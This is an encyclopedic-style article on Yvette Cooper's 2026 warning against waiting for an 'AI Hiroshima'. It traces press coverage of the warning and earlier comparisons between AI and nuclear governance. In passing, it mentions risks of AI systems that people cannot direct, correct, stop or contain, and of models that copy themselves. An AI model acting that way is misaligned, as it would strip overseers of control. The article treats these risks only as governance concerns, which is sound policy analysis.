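# Yvette Cooper's "AI Hiroshima" warning and the comparison between AI and nuclear governance

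## What Cooper said in July 2026

In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then Foreign Secretary of the United Kingdom, called on governments to agree international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) before it causes a disaster. She wrote that countries had reached agreement on nuclear technology only after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, and that the world could not wait for an AI equivalent. The passage is two sentences in an essay mostly about Britain, Europe and the United States. It raises an older question of whether governments can agree rules for a dangerous technology before it has done great harm, and whether the history of nuclear weapons is any guide to how they might.

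The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Japan, on 6 August 1945, in the last weeks of the Second World War, and another on Nagasaki three days later. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. A single bomb from one aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima. The exact death toll is unknown, but the usual estimate for Hiroshima alone is about 140,000 by the end of 1945. Saudi Gazette's *Outrage as Trump compares Iran strikes to Japan atomic bombing* (2025) gives that figure for both cities together. Survivors have suffered psychological trauma and a higher risk of cancer. The American, British and Canadian governments had kept the bomb project secret, so most of the world learned at the same time that the weapon existed and what it did to a city.

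Cooper argues that nuclear governance was reactive, meaning that governments agreed rules because a disaster had happened. She says AI governance has to be preventive, with governments agreeing rules before the technology causes a disaster.

### The essay and the interview

Cooper made the case in a Guardian interview published on 5 July and in an essay, *Britain’s place in the new world order* (2026), published the next day in The World Today, the magazine of Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs. Chatham House has since moved most of the essay into an archive for members and subscribers. Only the title, summary and first three paragraphs remain public, and none of them mentions Hiroshima.

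The general reader therefore sees the famous sentences in press reports. Some outlets had them before the essay was published. The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026), a Bloomberg report in a Malaysian newspaper, quotes them from an advance statement. Others quoted the essay once it was out. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'* quotes Cooper as writing that, on nuclear technology, "international agreement came only after the world saw the terrifying power" of the bomb at Hiroshima and "asked what would happen if it fell into the wrong hands". She concludes: "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act." The English versions are almost identical, so there is little doubt about the wording.

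Reports of the quotation often left out the half about the wrong hands. The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*, for example, ends it at the word Hiroshima. The omission matters because the missing clause explains why Cooper thinks the shock led to agreement. On Cooper's account, governments saw what the bomb could do and then worried about who else might get one. That concern is about non-proliferation, or keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. Rules based on it would deal largely with who may have the most capable AI.

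Her remarks to the Guardian were similar. "There is amazing potential here, but there is also huge risk," she said, and she described a world that already has "malign actors who will use technology against us". She named state-backed criminal groups, extremists and terrorists, along with "hybrid threats", the usual term for hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and cyberattacks. All of these threats involve people misusing technology. Much of the worry about AI among researchers is instead about loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The passages newspapers quoted from Cooper don't address this directly.

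Cooper made two large claims about the importance of the subject. In the essay, she wrote that AI could become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade". In the interview, she said she expected it to be "the dominant foreign policy issue that we deal with over the next two years". The first claim is a hedged judgement about danger, while the second is a forecast about what will occupy foreign ministers, which could come true even if the danger turned out to be modest.

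Cooper hoped that Britain would take a leading role and build consensus on safety principles and standards with states such as China and the United States, according to *Apel o globalne reguły w sprawie AI* (2026), the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik's version of an agency report. Her essay appealed to practical benefits as well as fear, arguing that countries could enjoy the benefits of new technology only with "sufficient international consensus on how to approach safety and guardrails". Britain's credential for this role was the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which brought together political leaders and technology executives, including Elon Musk, at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. She wrote that Britain now had to "put our convening power to work".

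*UK's Cooper*, a report by the Malaysian news agency Bernama, set Cooper's warning beside two others. A United Nations panel on AI had said earlier that month that the gap between what AI can do and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had said that AI-powered cyberattacks could be months away. The Star also cited Mythos, a model whose release the American company Anthropic had at first limited for fear that people would use it to find weaknesses in computer systems. In April, the British government's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and shown that it could exploit such weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), which cited Reuters.

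### A short passage in an essay about alliances

Cooper's Chatham House essay covers much more than AI, though the news coverage gives the impression that AI is its main subject. The summary lists four sources of trouble: geopolitical instability, economic coercion, AI and climate change. It proposes working more closely with Europe and cooperating more outside the big trading blocs. Cooper opens with war in Europe, a closed strait that raises the price of petrol, cyberattacks that shut down British firms, and gangs that smuggle people across the border. Her second paragraph mentions "technological change" only in passing.

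*Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules*, an article on the news portal GMX, is the fullest account in English of the middle of the essay. In that part of the essay, Cooper argued that Europe must prepare for a future in which the United States is no longer the main guarantor of peace and democracy, whoever is president. "We should no longer expect the US to play the role it once did," she wrote, and "reduced dependence on any single ally will make us stronger". She wanted a new security structure for Europe with "a more European NATO at its core", and a settled partnership with the European Union instead of "endless incremental bargaining".

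Cooper's call for AI rules that both the United States and China would accept is harder to carry out than it looks on its own, because the main theme of her essay was that Britain should count on Washington less. The Next Web pointed out that shared AI rules are hardest to reach in a world where the United States pulls back. Cooper's answer, as far as the quoted passages give one, is that Britain can bring countries together. She does not seem to have addressed whether a country that is loosening its ties to one of the two main AI powers can also bring that power into negotiations.

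Her own government had been trying a different route. In April Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, to gain some influence over a technology that the United States and China dominate. The two approaches are compatible, since middle powers might draft principles and then take them to the larger ones. But Kendall was describing work already under way between institutes that test AI models, whereas the agreement Cooper described did not exist. Cooper had at least dealt with China recently. In Beijing at the start of June, she defended the government's warmer relations with China against critics who wanted a harder line, according to Alliance News' *UK's Cooper in Beijing defends warming relations towards China* (2026).

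### From the order of events to the size of the explosion

Cooper's comparison is about timing. Agreement on nuclear technology came after a shock, and she wants agreement on AI to come before one. She gives no estimate of how many people AI might kill, although many outlets reported her as if she had.

GMX put a "'Hiroshima' threat" in its headline and opened the article with a "Hiroshima"-style threat to humanity, a few lines above the full quotation. The phrase probably started with the Guardian, because the web address of its interview, linked in InternetUA's *Загроза десятиліття* (2026), contains the words "Hiroshima-style threat". The comparison became stronger in translation. The headline of CNN Indonesia's *Ancaman AI Tanpa Regulasi Disebut Setara Tragedi Bom Hiroshima* (2026) equates the threat from unregulated AI with the tragedy of the Hiroshima bomb. In China, IT之家's *英国外交大臣库珀警告：AI或成未来10年最大安全挑战*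 (2026) had a sober headline about the greatest security challenge of the decade, but its text, citing the Guardian, said that without international rules the threat to humanity would match the American bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

TechWeb's *英外交大臣发严厉警告：AI失控危害堪比广岛核爆，呼吁中美牵头监管* (2026) departed further from the text. It compares the harm from out-of-control AI to the Hiroshima explosion and describes Cooper as calling on China and the United States to lead regulation. Her examples were of hostile people, and she wanted Britain to lead. A Swiss version, Meier's *Britische Ministerin warnt* (2026), has AI development setting off a "Hiroshima effect", which could mean the blast or the agreement that followed it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its machine-written summary, *UK Foreign Secretary Warns of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urges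 Global Regulation*, contains the same error, describing the risks of AI as "comparable to nuclear weapons". The monitor correctly classified the story as a hazard, meaning harm that is plausible but has not yet occurred.

Other editors kept closer to her meaning. Bernama wrote in its headline that the world cannot wait for an "AI Hiroshima". The National's headline, *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026), used her own claim without mentioning Hiroshima. Nasz Dziennik called its report simply an appeal for global rules on AI.

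The two claims are open to different objections. Doubt that AI could destroy a city in an instant is an objection to the headline, but it hardly affects the essay's argument, which depends on whether the nuclear rules really needed the bomb and whether AI rules can be made without a similar catastrophe. The headline's idea of scale does come from Cooper, though. By speaking of an AI equivalent of Hiroshima, she assumed that AI could do something terrible enough to deserve the name, but she did not argue for this in the passages in circulation.

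### What she left open

In the quoted passages, Cooper asked for "safety and guardrails" and wanted to bring countries together to achieve them, but she named no specific rules. She might have meant tests before a company releases a model, limits on what certain groups can obtain, a promise by states not to use AI in some kinds of attack, or something else. Statement's *British Foreign Secretary Warns of Hiroshima Moment for AI*, a commentary on an English-language site of the Slovak newspaper Štandard, places her among those who want "an AI moratorium or tighter rules". Only "tighter rules" fits the quotations, because she doesn't ask anyone to stop developing AI in any of them.

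She also named no institution, although several already existed. One was the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles and a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, drew up in 2023, when Japan held the chair. In the *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*, the British and Japanese governments promise to promote the process further and to work together through an international network of bodies that measure and evaluate advanced AI. Cooper wanted China involved, and China belongs to neither the G7 nor the process, which may be why she did not name it.

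Cooper did not say how binding the rules should be, or how anyone would check that a state or company was keeping its commitments. The phrase "consensus on principles" suggests something looser than a treaty, though the nuclear comparison suggests stricter rules, since nuclear agreements include legal duties and inspections.

It is also unclear what event would count as an AI Hiroshima. Governments need some idea of this to know what they are trying to prevent, and Hiroshima itself is only a rough guide. The United States, which had built the bomb first, used it deliberately in wartime, with Britain's consent. The closest parallel would be an attack with AI by a leading AI power. Cooper instead gave examples of criminals, terrorists and hostile states using AI against countries like Britain. An accident with an AI system that nobody could stop would be different again. Rules that guard well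 against one of these might do little to prevent the others.

Gaps are to be expected in a magazine essay on the whole of British foreign policy, since ministers commonly use such essays to suggest an aim and leave the design to officials. But these gaps matter more because Cooper left the job before she could fill them.

### Two weeks in office

Cooper had been Foreign Secretary in Keir Starmer's government since September 2025. When her essay appeared, Andy Burnham, mayor of Greater Manchester until June, was close to replacing Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister. On 23 June, Harding's *Will Burnham appoint 10th foreign secretary since Brexit?* (2026) said Labour had virtually avoided a leadership race and counted Cooper among those "jockeying for position". Around the beginning of July, the security writer Edward Lucas called her "underwhelming" in *Britain's new PM*. He expected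 Burnham to appoint someone else in her place and suggested Starmer himself and David Miliband, Foreign Secretary from 2007 to 2010, as possible successors. Two days after Cooper's essay, the New Statesman's summary of Bew's *The global crises Andy Burnham cannot escape* (2026) called Burnham the "PM-in-waiting".

The Next Web called the essay "among other things, a marker of ambition", because it was a sweeping statement on foreign policy published just when Labour figures were seeking places under a new leader. The timing fits that reading, and so does the essay's breadth, since it covers the whole of the job Cooper stood to lose. The article offers no other evidence of her motives. She might equally have expected to go and wanted to leave a statement of her views. Even if the essay was a bid for a place, the AI passage was probably not the main part of it, since relations with Europe and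 Washington take up much more of the text.

Starmer resigned as prime minister on 20 July, and the King asked Burnham to form a government, as Xinhua's *British new PM Burnham forms new cabinet* (2026) reported. The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), published that evening, lists Ed Miliband, David Miliband's younger brother, as Foreign Secretary and Cooper as Health and Social Care Secretary. Cooper left the Foreign Office exactly two weeks after publishing the essay. She stayed in the cabinet, but her new department has no responsibility for diplomacy on AI.

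The change of prime minister also disrupted the European half of her plan. Britain and the European Union had been due to hold a summit on 22 July, but Chatham House says it was postponed because of the change.

### First reactions

Other governments hardly responded. Statement's commentary, written while the essay was still news, records "no international response" to it. The reports of 6 and 7 July mostly repeat Cooper's words and add context, and they seem to include no reply from Washington, Beijing or a British opposition party. Their silence is poor evidence of what foreign governments thought about the idea, because commentators already expected Cooper to leave as Foreign Secretary and foreign ministries had good reason to wait for her successor.

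Japan's apparent silence is more interesting, because Japanese governments do object to some uses of Hiroshima. In June 2025 Donald Trump compared American strikes on Iran to the atomic bombings, saying both had ended a war, and Japan condemned the remark, as Saudi Gazette reported. Trump was using the bombing to justify an attack, whereas Cooper used it as an example of what the world should avoid, which is much closer to how Japan itself speaks of it.

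The few people who responded in print tended to accept that AI is dangerous but dispute the details. A writer in Statement thought AI was "far from being an atomic bomb" but agreed that it could change the balance of power faster than law and politics could respond. *The Real Hiroshima Risk*, a post by the blogger eaarthnet, attributes the headline version of the argument to Cooper, that AI is a danger on the scale of Hiroshima. It accepts the danger but blames it on companies that keep intelligence for themselves. That complaint is about whom to trust with the technology, and it would apply to almost any agreement between governments that left the same companies in charge.

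In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, published three days after Burnham took office, the AI policy specialists Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) set out what he had inherited. They praised Britain's part in international talks on AI and the work of the AI Security Institute, which they say is the only body outside the United States with early access to Mythos. Cooper had wanted to use much the same "convening power", but Cavanaugh and Singer mention neither her essay nor her proposal.

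## Earlier comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons

People had been comparing AI with nuclear weapons for more than a decade before Cooper did. Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and politicians, executives and academics took up the comparison after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. They used it to make different points. Some were talking about how many people AI might kill. Some wanted an AI equivalent of the agency that inspects nuclear plants, while others wanted an equivalent of the programme that built the bomb, which is nearly the opposite proposal. Still others were thinking of the responsibility of the scientists who made the weapon and the politicians who took charge of it.

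### Danger on the scale of nuclear war

The best-known comparison of the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta had signed.

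Read literally, the sentence is about priorities, and someone could sign it while believing that AI was much less likely than nuclear war to kill everyone. But the center's own headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters that scientists had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war" (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). The center itself had therefore begun turning a statement about priorities into a claim about the size of the risk. Three years later the press made much the same change to a careful sentence in Cooper's essay.

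The statement gives no probability of extinction and does not describe how AI would cause it, which made the statement easy to sign but hard to test. Musk went further than the signatories, calling AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) counted his remark among the nuclear comparisons of that period.

Bill Gates had made a much milder comparison in March 2019, at the opening of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). The world "hasn't had that many technologies that are both promising and dangerous", he said. The Stanford Daily's *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* quotes his next sentence: "We had nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, and so far so good." Stanford HAI's own account paraphrases the nuclear part and omits the reassurance. Gates was talking about power stations as well as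 bombs, and he seems to have thought that people had handled both tolerably well. Most later speakers have not used the nuclear record as encouragement.

### An agency like the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects it to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. A similar agency for AI became the most popular nuclear-inspired proposal in 2023, but Chesterman had already sketched an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021).

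Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, focused mainly on the bargain behind the IAEA. Countries got help with the peaceful uses of nuclear technology in return for promising not to seek the bomb and accepting checks that they were keeping the promise. He wanted his proposed AI agency to enforce a few "red lines", above all against weaponised AI and AI that nobody could contain, and he left most other risks to industry standards and national law. He acknowledged that the comparison is weak in one respect, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, while he expected AI weapons to be cheaper and easier to hide.

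Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea to a much larger audience. He named the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, according to the historian Röhrlich in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. On 22 May he and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out a fuller version in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant future systems far more capable than AI that matches people.

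Under their proposal, an international authority would oversee any project above a set threshold of capability or of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. The authority could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and limit how widely they deployed a model. Tracking compute and electricity use might make this workable. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow. The authority would deal only with existential risk and would let each country decide questions such as what a chatbot may say. Models well below the threshold, including open-source ones, would not need licences or audits.

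The "IAEA for AI" that OpenAI proposed would be stronger than the actual IAEA, which checks what happens to nuclear material but leaves the licensing of reactors to national regulators. OpenAI's proposal in effect gave an international inspectorate the powers of a domestic licensing authority. Altman had also suggested an AI counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

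At a June 2023 briefing, a journalist asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres whether the UN should convene talks on AI. He said he would be favourable to an AI agency "inspired by" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Asked to expand, he praised the IAEA as a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He added that only member states could create such a body.

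Guterres returned to the idea on 18 July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, which Britain convened. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) named three possible models: the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science. These bodies do very different work, so the speech left open which kind of body AI needed. He also raised some of the objections himself, noting that powerful models were already publicly available, that private companies led the field, and that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world "leaving very little trace".

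By then the proposal had organised supporters and opponents. In *Going Nuclear?*, an article for the Belgrade think tank CIRSD, Backovsky and Bryson list Altman and the AI ethics specialists Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus among the proposal's advocates. Several of the critics they name came from the nuclear field.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is the other executive often associated with the idea. *AGI by 2035?* (Ibon, 2025) reports that he called for an international research hub like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries share, and an oversight body like the IAEA. It does not quote him, though, and he was vaguer in longer interviews that year. In February he said that rules for AI had "to be international", but *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (Axios, 2025) adds that he had no specific recipe for getting there. He gave climate change as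 a reason for doubt, saying "There seems to be less cooperation."

By the summer of 2026 the executives had largely turned to other regulatory models. Hassabis now wanted a body like FINRA, through which American brokerages police themselves (The Next Web, *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a body like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe AI models. On 2 July Altman proposed a forum led by the United States, and Chesterman and Hall (2026) complained in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that his article did not mention the UN. When Cooper returned to the nuclear comparison four days later, the industry that had popularised the IAEA as a model was mostly asking for American institutions.

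### A second Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission described AGI as AI that equals or surpasses people across all kinds of thinking, and put the AGI program first in its annual recommendations. It suggested multiyear government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for the supplies they needed.

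In 2025 Chris Wright, the US Energy Secretary, called the race for AI "Manhattan Project 2". His department runs Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, two national laboratories that began as Manhattan Project sites. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research using the department's laboratories, data and supercomputers. The order described an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

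The commission and the president both invoked the Manhattan Project, but for rather different plans. The commission wanted to acquire a capability before China did. The Genesis Mission is closer to a shared research facility, which a government could want even without a rival. Both plans borrow the Manhattan Project's funding, urgency and state role, and both treat 1945 as a success. Cooper's comparison starts from the destruction of Hiroshima that year. A separate objection is that describing AI as a race may make an agreement with China less likely, which applies much more to the commission's proposal than to Cooper's.

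### The "Oppenheimer moment"

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War and afterwards argued for international control of atomic energy. Christopher Nolan's film about him came out in July 2023, during the first wave of public alarm about chatbots. Nolan told interviewers that AI researchers were calling the present their "Oppenheimer moment". Hinton had told The New York Times that May that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about pursuing whatever is "technically sweet" when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, though he had since stopped doing so.

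In April 2024 Austria held a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. Alexander Schallenberg, the Austrian foreign minister, described the present as "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation" and urged states to agree rules that would keep humans in control of the decision to kill. This is the closest earlier official comparison to Cooper's, since a serving foreign minister was using the bomb to argue for rules now. Cooper's warning, however, was about AI in general rather than one class of weapon.

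The meaning of "Oppenheimer moment" is unclear. If it refers to the first atomic test in July 1945, the device already exists and its makers can only regret it or try to contain it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, chose an earlier point when he published the extinction statement. He said people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists were having "before the creation of the atomic bomb". In his comparison, there is still time to decide what to build.

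Comparisons with Oppenheimer place responsibility mainly on scientists. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, places it on politicians, arguing that they have a duty to listen when the builders of a technology warn that it could end humanity. It cites the story that some Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but went ahead after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. AI scientists, the commentary argues, have made no calculation that lets them say the same. The contrast is fair and supports caution. It gives less clear support to the commentary's other claim, that the threat is greater than the one the world saw in 1945, because a risk that nobody has calculated could turn out to be small.

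### The Hiroshima AI Process

When Cooper wrote, some AI rules were already named after Hiroshima, though the name had little to do with the bomb. The G7 leaders met in the city in May 2023 because their host, the Japanese prime minister Fumio Kishida, represented a Hiroshima constituency. They visited the Peace Memorial Museum and issued a statement on nuclear disarmament. Separately, they told their ministers to start talks on generative AI, which produces text and images, and named the talks after the host city.

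The leaders published the resulting principles and code of conduct on 30 October 2023. The code has eleven items for companies, several of which directly concern safety. Under these, companies should test models for dangerous behaviour before and after release, watch for misuse, share information about incidents, and publish what each model can and cannot do. They should also protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run it. Other items cover labels for AI-generated content, safety research, technical standards, personal data and copyright, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and health.

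The code lists nuclear weapons among the risks companies should look for. They should consider whether a model could make it easier for someone to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The list also includes models that copy themselves.

Since February 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow the voluntary code, but it sends no inspectors. Seven governments agreed on AI safety practices within six months without a catastrophe to prompt them, so voluntary preventive governance was possible. Cooper, however, compares AI governance with nuclear agreements that bind states, and the Hiroshima AI Process is little evidence of whether governments would accept similar agreements on AI before a catastrophe.

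### What scholars have taken from the nuclear case

Academics have done more than politicians to examine how useful the comparison is. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or theory. Hatz searched academic databases and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and reports that paired AI with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", then followed up their references. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation, or only called for existing law to cover particular military uses of AI.

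Some authors have studied the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the shock of the bomb briefly made radical plans respectable, including the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues focus on why that plan failed. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent, and from this Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

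Writers on security strategy borrowed nuclear concepts more than nuclear institutions. Hendrycks and two co-authors adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each power would know that rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure, which might deter it from seeking dominance through superintelligence. These writers tend to agree, though, that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons. Stafford and colleagues modelled it as a mixture of an arms race and a race for patents. In their model, investment in safety can increase total risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

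The remaining works cover international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Many of the international proposals treat advanced chips like uranium, as a physical input that governments can control more easily than software. The domestic works draw on the rules for nuclear power stations. One proposes requiring AI developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, and another studies how nuclear liability law might apply to a catastrophe caused by AI. Hatz finds the domestic works quite optimistic, which makes some sense because a government can adopt such rules without a rival's consent.

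The authors disagree most sharply about secrecy. Before the war, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission results secret, and Grace judges that he had limited or ambiguous success. Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. He concludes that an AI developer cannot rely on a secret lead to leave safety work until the end, because its rivals would be close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe go further and argue that secrecy damages deliberation inside governments and trust between them.

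They also disagree about whether compliance can be checked. Many think AI software is too changeable and too easy to hide for nuclear-style inspections, while Baker argues that the problem becomes manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods early. Most works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits, even when they describe parts of it as useful.

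Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even though the two technologies differ so much. It provides concepts for thinking about rivalry between powers, and working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI can provide warnings. The comparison also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen once seriously considered equally ambitious proposals for nuclear weapons.

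Hatz's argument is persuasive as a defence of careful scholarship. It is less clear that it helps a politician who has only two sentences for the comparison and can hardly explain the differences that Hatz thinks give it much of its value. Her selection rules also favour her conclusion. They would have excluded a work that rejected the comparison and recommended nothing, so the 43 works are mostly by people who had already found something useful in nuclear history. Hatz discusses the critics, but her sample does not fairly represent opinion on whether to use the comparison at all. She also notes that the literature's focus has shifted from the 1940s towards the IAEA and later arms control treaties as AI has advanced, and suggests that the most relevant parallel may change faster than researchers can study it.

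### The timing argument before Cooper

Cooper borrowed an order of events from the nuclear case, in which disaster came before agreement. Chesterman had already made that point in 2021. In 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA, people were still feeling the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chesterman wrote that the biggest difference between nuclear control in the 1950s and AI today was that AI had produced no "comparably visceral evidence of its destructive power". Without such evidence, he thought, meaningful global rules would be difficult to agree. He predicted that governments would have to build the institutions "in a hurry" after a first AI emergency if they wanted to prevent a second.

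Others drew similarly discouraging lessons from this history. Hatz cites Bodini (2024) and Wasil (2024) for the contrast between the broad agreement that followed Hiroshima and the lack of agreement about AI's risks. *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023), from Chatham House, which later published Cooper's essay, names deep fear of nuclear war as one of the main motives for founding the IAEA. All these writers treat the lack of a comparable shock from AI as a reason to expect that AI rules will be hard to get, while Cooper treats it as a reason to hurry.

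The call to act early also predated Cooper's warning. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that "we can't just be reactive" because existential risk was possible, and gave nuclear energy as an example of a technology with that property. In an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Hassabis said researchers should work out the risk and deal with it "ahead of time", because waiting until "after the fact" could be extremely risky with such a powerful technology. Neither mentioned Hiroshima. Cooper combined the historical observation that agreement followed the bomb with the demand to act earlier on AI, in a form short enough for a headline.

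On the day Cooper's essay appeared, Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall published much the same argument in Singapore's Straits Times. They wrote that the world should not wait for an AI catastrophe before building the institutions to prevent one. They did not mention Hiroshima, and they were far more specific. They proposed an international agency that would gather evidence, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and help governments that lack expertise, but would not license every model. Cooper wanted consensus with the United States and China, while Chesterman and Hall thought a coalition of willing states should start without waiting for either, so that neither could hold up the process.

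If fear after Hiroshima gave governments the will to agree, as Cooper's history suggests, something else has to supply it when there has been no disaster. Chesterman and Hall looked to the concern about AI already visible among security professionals, students and workers, and wanted governments to use it to build institutions before it faded. Cooper appealed to the benefits of AI and to Britain's ability to bring countries together, which give governments reasons to meet but weaker reasons to accept limits.

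## The view that rules must come before a disaster

Cooper's argument from Hiroshima is easier to judge in steps. She did not number them herself, but the passages in circulation support this version:

1. Governments reached agreement on nuclear technology only after a catastrophe.
2. AI could do so much harm that the world cannot afford to wait for a catastrophe of its own.
3. Governments are able to agree rules for AI before a catastrophe happens.
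4. So governments should agree rules for AI now.

Premise 1 is Cooper's reading of history. According to Bernama, she saw "clear parallels" with the postwar consensus on nuclear safety that Britain helped to build, and complained that "there are no such agreements between global powers on AI". Premise 2 comes from her phrase "cannot afford to wait". She does not state premise 3 in the quoted passages, but her appeal makes little sense without it.

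The conclusion doesn't need premise 1. If AI is dangerous enough and early agreement is possible, governments should act whatever happened after 1945. The history is a warning about what governments tend to do if nobody pushes them. But it also makes premise 3 of Cooper's argument harder to believe, because if governments needed a disaster like Hiroshima before they would agree on nuclear rules, they may need a similar one before they agree on AI.

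Cooper's critics dispute different steps of her argument. Some historians reject premise 1 because they doubt that Hiroshima produced the nuclear agreements. People who think the danger of AI is exaggerated reject premise 2. Premise 3 has the most opponents. Some think only a shock will make governments accept binding limits, some doubt that anyone could check compliance, and some think governments have done too little about the warnings they already have. Other critics object to using nuclear history as a guide to AI at all. A person could also accept every step and still think that talking about Hiroshima does more harm than good.

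### The case against waiting

Governments usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, which works when the first accidents are small enough to recover from. Greminger (2026), who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* that an unrestrained AI race could have "devastating – and irreversible" consequences, and describes the efforts so far as mostly disjointed and reactive. Some of the damage would be hard to undo even if nobody died. For example, if someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, no government can collect all the copies.

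Rules also take a long time to negotiate. Soviet delegates proposed an end to nuclear tests in May 1955, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban in August 1963. It took eight years to reach the final round of talks, which, according to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, began only three weeks before the signing. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists 17 separate years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading military powers met to discuss arms control. Many of those meetings produced nothing that lasted.

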